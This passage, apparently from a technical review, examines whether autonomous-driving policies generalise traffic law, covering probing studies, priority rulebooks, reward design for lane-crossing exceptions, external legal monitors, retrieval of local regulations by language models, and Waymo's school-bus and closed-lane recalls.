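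Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tested two policies in a driving simulator, one trained with the RL algorithm PPO and the other by imitation, both on scenes from Waymo's recordings. They removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 new scenes. With all the other vehicles gone, both policies left the road more often and made less progress, even though an empty road should be easier. Both had evidently come to rely on the presence of other cars, which were almost always there in training. The effect shrank as the number of training scenes grew. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) describes a similar risk, that a car might learn to associate heavy traffic with daytime, and presents an RL training method designed to prevent policies from learning such associations.

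None of these simulator tests switches a signal from red to green while keeping everything else the same. The closest equivalent for an RL policy is still the Tartu experiment with hidden stop lines.

### Looking inside the network

A paired test shows that a cue affects the car's behaviour, but not how. Probing examines the network's internal activity. A researcher records this activity in many scenes and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact about the scene from it, such as whether the light is red. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information in an accessible form, but may not use it.

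Jeon and colleagues trained probes on driving policies' internal activity to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. They compared these with probes trained on the policies' raw input, using F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. For the RL policy trained on 100 scenes, using internal activity raised F1 by 0.05 at one second and 0.06 at four. For the policy trained on 10,000 scenes, the gain was about the same at one second but had disappeared at four. That policy seems to have kept only the information it needed for the next moment. This could be a problem for yielding, since a driver giving way at a roundabout often has to judge where a car will be several seconds later.

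They then altered the internal activity directly, for instance by changing what the network encoded about another car so that the car appeared to be heading into the policy's path. The policy's plan changed as intended in 37 of 58 such cases. So the RL policy's predictions about other road users influence its plans, which is a precondition for yielding. However, the researchers read the plan with another probe and did not let the policy drive on, so it's unclear how much its actual driving would have changed. They also left out all scenes with traffic lights, so the study can't show whether the policy represents a signal's colour.

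A network can also represent the cues that the law depends on without obeying the law much better. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation model to encode the colour of the light and the position of the stop line in part of its internal activity. They also gave braking and pulling away more weight in training. The share of red lights at which the model overshot the line fell only from 7.3 to 6.8 per cent, and needless stops at green lights rose from 3.2 to 3.9 per cent. The original model may already have had this information, or the new one may have made little use of it.

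Some driving models write out their reasoning, but this is not a reliable guide to the cues they follow. A model that writes "the light is green, so I can go" may be going for some other reason. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted altered premises into the written reasoning and found that the planned paths did not change in proportion. In one scene with a green light, removing the reasoning altogether barely changed two models' planned paths.

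*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) tests whether attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each part of its input, explain how PlanT 2.0 drives. Its paired test removes each object from the scene in turn and measures how the driving changes.

Researchers could study priority in the same way. They could train a probe to identify which of two cars has right of way, reverse that information inside the network, and see which car goes first. But this would only work on a policy that can observe priority, and most of the RL policies tested on new layouts could not.

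## Can a policy handle exceptions and laws that change?

German drivers generally may not cross a solid line, but they may cross one to get past something blocking their lane. A policy that has learned to keep to its own side of solid lines will act correctly on almost every road, but it will wrongly stay behind a broken-down van.

A policy can just as easily make the opposite mistake and try to pass a queue at a red light, which also fills the lane with stationary vehicles but requires the driver to wait. The policy must therefore learn what justifies the exception, but it has few chances to do so because blocked lanes are rare in ordinary traffic. Some exceptions depend on a person's instructions rather than road conditions, as when a police officer waves cars through a red light.

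### Ranking the rules

One way to describe exceptions is to rank the rules, so that a more important rule can override a lesser one. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, introduced this idea for nuTonomy's driverless cars. In the paper, a rule is a function that takes everything that happens on a drive, including what other road users do, and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse violation. A speed-limit rule could return the number of seconds the car spent above the limit.

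A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. The order may be incomplete, in which case some drives can't be compared and the engineers are free to choose between them. The definition still applies when every option breaks some rule, and the car then picks the least bad one.

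*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a broken-down vehicle. Its three rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane. It grades each violation in whole steps, with 0 meaning no violation.

| What the car does | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
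| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes and does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Passes, gets furthest and does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Stays in its lane behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Stays in its lane and hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The comparison starts with the collision column and moves to the next column only to break a tie. The crash comes last, and waiting comes second to last because it makes so little progress. The other three options tie until the lane column, where passing and returning has the best value.

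If lane keeping ranked above progress, the car would wait and never get past. But the order in the table is too permissive for the German rule, because it would also let the car cross a solid line to overtake a slow tractor. Censi and colleagues avoid this in one example by splitting progress into two rules. Getting past a blockage ranks above lane keeping, while taking a short path ranks below it. The exception then applies only to blockages, and somebody still has to define what counts as one.

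They also show that changing the priorities changes how their planner passes a stationary vehicle. It squeezed past without leaving the lane when lane keeping ranked above clearance, but crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked higher.

Most RL rewards add penalties together instead of ranking them. If a step of lost progress counts 1 and a step of lane violation counts w, the total penalty is 1 + w for passing and returning and 5 for waiting. The car passes only if w is below 4, and a different conflict may need a different weight.

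Weights can reproduce a strict ranking if there is a cap on each violation. In the example, lane violations go no higher than 3 and progress violations no higher than 6, so the ranking is the same as that of a single score:

score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

Passing and returning scores 5, waiting scores 20 and crashing scores 48. No combination of lesser violations can score as high as a collision. Halder and colleagues use this kind of conversion because it is fast. Their planner took 0.38 seconds on average, while optimising the rules one after another took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in about half of 1,750 test scenarios.

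The planner finds trajectories by search, without learning. Using the same score as an RL penalty would give a weaker guarantee, because RL maximises an average. A 1 per cent chance of a collision would add only 0.32 to the average score, less than one step of lane violation would add, so the policy could still accept a small risk of crashing to stay in its lane.

### Training a policy to cross the line

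*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) builds a small rulebook into an RL reward. Avoiding collisions ranks first, and staying in the lane and staying on the road tie for second. All three penalties normally have full weight, but when the car approaches an object blocking its lane, the weights of the two lower rules drop to 0.1.

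*Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Qin, 2023), the master's thesis behind the paper, gives enough detail to calculate how reducing the lane penalty near an obstacle changes the reward. The penalty is the distance driven outside the lane multiplied by the car's sideways offset. A car that drives 20 metres at an offset of 3.5 metres, one lane's width, would lose 70 at full weight but only 7 near an obstacle. Finishing in the correct lane adds 60, so the detour and finish together total −10 at full weight and +53 at the reduced weight, ignoring the discount. Finishing in the wrong lane adds only 10, which gives the policy a reason to return to the correct lane.

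Although this reward uses a rulebook, it is still a weighted sum. The reduced weights encourage the policy to make the exception, but the lane penalty has no cap, so the rules aren't strictly ranked.

During training, software with access to the obstacle's true position switches the weights. During testing, the policy receives only an image from a virtual camera above the car, showing the road, the obstacle and the planned path, and it has to recognise from that image when to leave its lane.

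Qin used 1,000 scenarios in a single CARLA town, 800 for training and 200 for evaluation. Each scenario is an 80-metre stretch of road with a randomly chosen object in the lane. Qin trained the policy on ordinary driving for the first 3,000 of its 40,000 steps and on blocked lanes for the rest.

The researchers compared two RL algorithms. Rainbow learns directly from what happens on its drives, while DreamerV3 also learns to predict what the camera will show next and trains on those predictions. Both had versions that controlled steering and acceleration directly. DreamerV3 also had a version that set only the car's sideways position and left the driving to a conventional controller.

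| Policy | Ordinary reward | Reward with rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, direct control | Almost no completed drives | Almost no completed drives |
| DreamerV3, direct control | Almost no completed drives | Almost no completed drives |
| DreamerV3, choosing a sideways position | Learned the task | Learned faster and did better |

Qin reports that the best version completed more than 70 per cent of its evaluation drives after sufficient training. The paper shows learning curves but no final completion rates. The rulebook helped, but it mattered much less than what the policy controlled, since it made no clear difference to policies with direct control.

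Every test scenario involved the same exception as training, a blocked lane, in the same town. Because starting points were random, some test stretches of road probably overlapped with training ones. The result shows that a policy can learn one exception and apply it to new objects in new positions, but not that it would recognise a different exception, or even the same one in another town.

The successful policy also couldn't wait, because its target speed was fixed. It could only go around the obstacle or run into it. It never had to decide, as a human driver does, whether the situation justified crossing the line. The scenarios also do not specify any oncoming traffic that it would have had to let pass first.

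Some evidence suggests that the policy did more than swerve by rote. In one of Qin's examples, the object stood near the side of the road, and the car passed it without breaking any of the three rules. Most failures also came from poor driving skill rather than from misapplying the law. Usually the car returned to its lane too early and hit the obstacle, and sometimes it changed lanes too late. In another example, it left the road and hit something at the roadside. The reduced weight on staying on the road may have contributed, although the collision penalty stayed the same.

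A paired test would be more informative. A tester could replace the broken-down van with the last car in a queue at a red light, and give the policy the option of stopping. If the policy still pulled out, it would have learned to go around stationary objects, which isn't what the exception allows.

### When the law changes

A law can also change after training has ended. During the 2022 Winter Olympics, Beijing reserved some lanes for participants and banned private cars from them. A policy that stores its rules only in its network's parameters would need retraining to obey the ban, and again when the lanes reopened. In *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out that retraining is expensive, could keep vehicles off the road for a long time, and makes little sense for a temporary rule.

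One alternative is to make the rule part of the observation. The self-play policy could handle left-hand traffic in Singapore because it observed the direction of each lane. But this works only for rules that the designers anticipated and varied in training. If a policy's observation doesn't show which lanes are reserved, the policy can't obey a ban on using them.

Liu and colleagues instead put the new rule in a monitor outside the policy. They write the law as a formula in temporal logic, so changing the law only means changing the formula. The system works like this:

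1. The RL policy chooses a lane and an acceleration, and a conventional program draws the path.
2. The monitor predicts whether the car would break the law on that path.
3. If the path is lawful, the car follows it. If not, a rule-based backup planner generates several others, removes the illegal and unsafe ones, and picks the best of the rest.
4. If the backup planner's choice is also unlawful, the car continues along the last path that passed the check.

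The tests ran in CARLA with a policy that had never trained on the rules in question. In the first test, the left lane of a three-lane road was reserved and a slow car was ahead. The policy pulled out into the reserved lane when it drove without the monitor, but overtook on the right when the monitor was added.

The second test varied how far ahead an overtaking car must be before it moves back in. One version of the rule required 12 metres, another required 18 metres minus 1.5 times the difference in speed in m/s, and a third required the longer of the two. For a car travelling 2 m/s faster than the one it overtakes, these come to 12, 15 and 15 metres. The policy moved back too early under all three versions, and each time the backup planner kept the car straight for longer, with no retraining needed between versions.

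Each of these demonstrations includes one other vehicle, and Liu and colleagues report no compliance rate. They also assume that the system can predict the other vehicle's movements correctly. On a busy road, a wrong prediction could make the monitor approve an illegal path or reject a lawful one.

A monitor also has difficulty with exceptions, because its formula has to contain them. A flat ban on the reserved lane would keep the car out even if a broken-down van blocked both other lanes. Rulebooks can handle such a conflict, but Censi and colleagues show that adding a new rule is generally sure to preserve the existing priorities only if the rule goes at the very bottom. They estimate that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200 rules, while their own cars used about 15.

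### Looking up the local rules

Writing formulas for every city is slow, so some researchers use a language model to read the law instead. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents DriveReg, a system in which one model describes the scene from camera images and a search program finds the relevant passages in local laws, driving manuals and court cases. A second model then judges whether each possible action, such as turning left or changing lanes, is legal and whether it is safe. To move to another city, the operator supplies that city's documents.

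The test set has 500 scenarios from Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles, of which 360 are written descriptions and 140 are real scenes. The hard written cases involve at least three rules or a local peculiarity. The table gives the share of actions whose legality each system judged correctly. The underlying language model is GPT-4o.

| Scenarios | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieved rules | DriveReg |
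|---|---|---|---|
| Written, normal | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Written, hard | 86% | 95% | 99% |
| Real, Boston | 86% | – | 94% |
| Real, Los Angeles | 91% | – | 95% |
| Real, Singapore | 84% | – | 91% |

Retrieval helped most in the hard cases. Without it, the model was particularly weak on local rules, such as Boston's requirement to stay in the right lane except to pass or prepare for a left turn. We would expect this if the model already knew the common rules and had to look up the unusual ones.

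GPT-4o alone was right at least 84 per cent of the time, so it had evidently learned a good deal of traffic law in training. The test is therefore weaker evidence about changed law than it seems. A cleaner test would give the system the same scene twice with two different sets of rules, at least one of them invented, and check whether its judgement changed. Many American cities allow a right turn on red, and DriveReg correctly rejects one in Singapore. But traffic in Singapore drives on the left, so a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic, and the example doesn't quite test the same manoeuvre under two laws.

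These percentages measure judgements rather than driving. In DriveReg's road test in Los Angeles, a human drove and the system only made recommendations. It took one to two seconds per decision, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres. Some of its errors came from mistaking solid lane markings for broken ones, which more legal text would not correct.

Jian and colleagues, whose April 2026 system lists what Chinese law requires and forbids in each scene, compared those lists with ones that people had written, using a score from 0 to 1 for shared words. Here are the results for several ways of using the same language model:

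| Method | Duties | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Model trained further on the legal texts | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Best ordinary retrieval method | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Retrieval through a catalogue of scene features | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The method in the second row comes closest to building the law into the model, and it barely helped. The model could recall rules, since it did well on questions like those in a driving theory test, but it had much more trouble working out which rules applied to a particular road. This result concerns language models rather than driving policies, but it suggests that knowing the text of a law and applying it to a scene are fairly separate abilities.

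Jian and colleagues also used their system as an onboard monitor in a Chinese competition, where 20 driving systems drove on real roads among simulated vehicles. In the 15 scenarios, which were meant to provoke violations, 85 per cent of the systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, and more than half failed to yield properly, for example to emergency vehicles or to pedestrians at marked crossings. The researchers suspect that many systems treat other road users as objects to avoid and have no representation of who has priority.

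Experts confirmed the violations that the monitor reported. But Jian and colleagues leave justified departures from the rules to future work, so such a monitor might also report a violation when a car lawfully crosses a solid line to pass a van.

### A lawful vehicle with an ignorant policy

External rules can make a vehicle obey a law that its policy has learned nothing about. In the Olympic-lane test, the policy headed for the reserved lane whether or not the monitor was running, and the monitor only stopped it from getting there. The car would break the law again if someone switched the monitor off or forgot to load the new formula.

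This was no surprise, since the policy had never trained on the ban. A policy trained with a monitor might keep attempting violations, because if the monitor always steps in first, the policy may never receive the penalty that would discourage them. None of these studies tests this by training a policy with a monitor and then removing the monitor.

The usual reply is that the public needs lawful vehicles, whichever component makes them lawful. A pedestrian on a crossing is equally safe whether the policy or the monitor stopped the car. Censi and colleagues take this view when they define rulebooks over what an outside observer can measure, not the car's internal states. They also want national regulations to settle the most important priorities after public debate, which is much easier with a written ranking than with millions of network parameters.

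Halder and colleagues recommend that a human operator or a separate automated verifier approve any manoeuvre that deliberately breaks a rule. Without approval, they recommend that the car fall back on a manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

The reply convincingly addresses whether a particular vehicle, with all its parts working, is fit for the road, but not whether its policy generalises traffic law. That question still matters in practice because a monitor covers only the rules that somebody has written down and depends on correct information about the scene. In all other situations, the car does what its policy has learned.

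A tester can investigate both questions on the same drives by recording how often the monitor intervenes. Suppose a car stops at all 100 red lights in its training town and all 100 in a new one, but the monitor intervenes twice in the first town and 30 times in the second. The car complies 100 per cent of the time in both towns. Without the monitor, the policy would comply about 98 per cent of the time in the first and 70 per cent in the second, or slightly more if it would sometimes have corrected itself in time.

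## What do driverless cars on public roads add?

On public roads, outsiders can usually observe only what the whole vehicle does. A commercial driverless system combines learned parts with hand-written ones and sometimes relies on advice from remote staff, and its developer discloses little about its training. Outsiders can therefore see that the system broke the law in a particular situation, but not why. The violation is evidence about RL only if we know that RL produced the behaviour.

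Public roads contain situations that no researcher designed, such as a school bus unloading beside a junction or a police officer standing in front of a green light. The most detailed public evidence is about Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

Violations by driver-assistance systems are harder to interpret because a human is supposed to supervise. In October 2025 the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's system after reports that cars had run red lights and driven against traffic. Drivers presumably prevented other violations, so the reported number understates how often the software would break the law on its own.

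### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus with active stop signals must stop and stay stopped. Georgia has a similar law. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around the front of it, near children getting off, and past its extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had likely happened before.

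Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Its software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

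If this explanation is right, the cars had detected the bus and had a rule for it, but that rule conflicted with another, and the wrong one took priority. The same would happen in a rulebook that ranked its rules in the wrong order. Waymo's fix reversed the order, so staying put for the bus now comes first. The new prediction method made the cars break an unrelated law, so a compliance test from before an update may be a poor guide to how the car behaves afterwards. Waymo does not say in the report which of these parts, if any, it had trained.

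Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 20 November, the Austin Independent School District complained in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 times a week. Five of these violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix.

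That can't explain the violations that followed. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district's total had reached 24 by 20 January 2026. Five more violations in almost nine weeks is about 0.6 a week, less than half the earlier rate. Part of the drop must be due to the winter holidays, when the buses weren't running. The fix probably helped in Austin, but it did not end the violations.

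### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the agency's filing as saying that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query will examine whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026).

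Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. The query allows NHTSA to ask questions and can lead the agency to demand another recall, but it is not a finding of fault or a finding that the fix failed.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it, because the period after it may be much longer. Suppose incidents had occurred at a constant rate from 20 August 2025, the date of the faulty release, until NHTSA opened the query. The fix was complete after 89 of those 443 days, so about 80 per cent of the incidents would have come later. If the real share was 60 per cent, the rate fell by more than half. But if NHTSA's count stopped at the end of January 2026, a constant rate would put only about 46 per cent of incidents after the fix, and a majority would mean that the rate had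 risen. NHTSA marks the total number of incidents as confidential, so the public can't do this calculation properly.

### Why the violations might have continued

The best account of a single later violation comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, it describes what happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January:

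1. A school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. The car sent a question to remote staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. An agent in Michigan answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

This may have been a simple human error. The car's query was the right one, because a bus with active signals triggers the legal duty, and with the correct answer the car would presumably have stayed where it was. But it was daylight and the weather was clear, so the need for a query suggests a weakness in the software's perception as well.

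We can't assume that the other incidents went the same way. Like violations in simulation, they have several possible explanations, with different implications for generalisation.

**The fix may have been too narrow.** It stopped cars from moving off to clear the way, but a car might still move off for another reason, such as a gap opening in its lane. If so, Waymo corrected the situation it had studied without making its cars follow the general duty to stay stopped. This would be the closest real-world parallel to a policy that has memorised its training scenarios, although hand-written code can have the same flaw if engineers write it around known cases.

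The cars may have learned the right rule but failed to detect the stop arm. This could still be a failure to generalise, if they recognise stop arms less reliably on unfamiliar buses or from unusual angles.

Remote staff may have caused some violations by giving the car wrong answers. Those violations would reveal little about the learned parts of the system, except that they had handed the decision to a person. A low violation rate would be equally uninformative if staff supplied the right answer most of the time.

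The cars' own records could distinguish between these explanations:

| Explanation | Did the software register the active signals? | What did remote staff do? | What would happen in a rerun with the error corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix too narrow | Yes | Nothing, or gave correct advice | The car still passes, since there is no wrong input to correct |
| Failed perception | No, or it was unsure | Nothing | The car stays stopped once it has the true state of the bus |
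| Staff error | It may have been unsure | Told the car that it could go | The car stays stopped once it has the right answer |

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for most of this information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It told Waymo to describe how the system detects stopped school buses and when the software or remote staff may let a car proceed. For each incident, it also asked for video, the car's planned path, its predictions about other road users, and any part remote staff played. Those records cover the period before the request, so NHTSA would need the same material for later incidents.

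### How often the cars comply, and how often people do

NHTSA also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, a number needed to turn the violation counts into a compliance rate. At 1.5 violations a week in Austin, Waymo's cars would have a compliance rate of 90 per cent if they met 15 stopped buses a week, and 99.9 per cent if they met 1,500.

In the same letter, NHTSA asks where each vehicle had operated, where each incident took place, and whether the system treats school buses differently in different places. If encounters and violations were listed by city, NHTSA could compare violation rates in cities where Waymo had just started with rates in cities where it had driven for years. This would be the closest available measure of a generalisation gap on real roads, although the new cities might also have different buses or busier streets, which could affect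 the rates.

The published counts can't replace such a comparison. By November 2025 Austin had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, but the difference may only reflect how many buses the cars met and how many of those had cameras. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Koopman argues that the known incidents are probably a small fraction of the total, because many places have no enforcement cameras on their buses. A lack of citations since March has the same limitation.

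Human drivers break this law too. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin, four of them while the Waymo car was standing still. Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, the company looked at how often people pass buses illegally, but its recall report doesn't include the figures.

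Waymo also claims to have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Even if this is right, crash rates don't measure whether the cars obey traffic law. A car that reliably avoids pedestrians can pass a stopped school bus every day without hitting anyone. The law requires it to wait partly because a child may appear too suddenly for any driver to react.

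A fair comparison of Waymo cars with human drivers would use the cameras on the buses. For the same routes and hours, a researcher could count how many of each had to stop and what share stayed stopped. The order of arrival also matters, because complying is easier behind a car that is already waiting.

### When a police officer overrules the traffic light

In November 2026, Waymo's cars also had trouble with kinds of exceptions that researchers have barely tested in simulation, including a police officer's hand signal, which overrides a traffic light. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for intersections under manual control and the other for closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles and that the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

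The school-bus failures were similar, since those cars also stopped and then left too soon. In both situations, the driver has to wait until somebody else folds in a stop arm or gives a new signal. The causes may be different, though. A car might ignore an officer because it doesn't recognise the gesture, or because it recognises it but gives more weight to the light. A paired test could help, with the same officer making the same gesture once at a red light and once at a green one. If the car waits only at the red light, it is obeying the light and not the officer.

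In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get past a rolling road block, in which a police car weaves across all the lanes of a freeway with its lights on to slow the traffic behind it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers being confused by his first rolling road block in California but staying behind the police car because the officer obviously didn't want to be overtaken. He had generalised correctly from other encounters with the police, without having learned a rule for this situation.

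California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways a few days before the recalls. It cited the road block and three cars that had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, and called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected to the closed lanes, and that it was still working on a remedy.

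The closed-lane incidents are better evidence of narrow fixes than the school bus incidents, because Waymo had already dealt with a closely related problem. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more incidents on freeways between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but within days three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

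A closed ramp and a closed lane both require a car to keep out. A system that had learned this rule in general, and could recognise both kinds of closure, should not have needed separate corrections. The wording of the November update suggests that it mainly kept cars away from places with closures, which would do little for a car that came across one anyway. But poor perception would also explain the need for separate corrections, and Wilkins quotes a complaint that the cars were "improperly recognizing" closed lanes as well as failing to avoid them. To distinguish poor perception from a failure to generalise the rule, investigators would have to establish whether the software had registered the cones as a closure before the car drove in.

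Companies can reduce such violations without the driving software learning any general duty. After NHTSA's administrator complained in July 2026 about Waymo's behaviour at emergency scenes, Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described two options for the industry, improving the technology or employing more remote staff who can step in. Hogan expects Waymo to solve unusual situations one recall at a time. This may well make the cars more lawful, but a situation that has already led to a recall is a poor test of generalisation because engineers have prepared the software for it.
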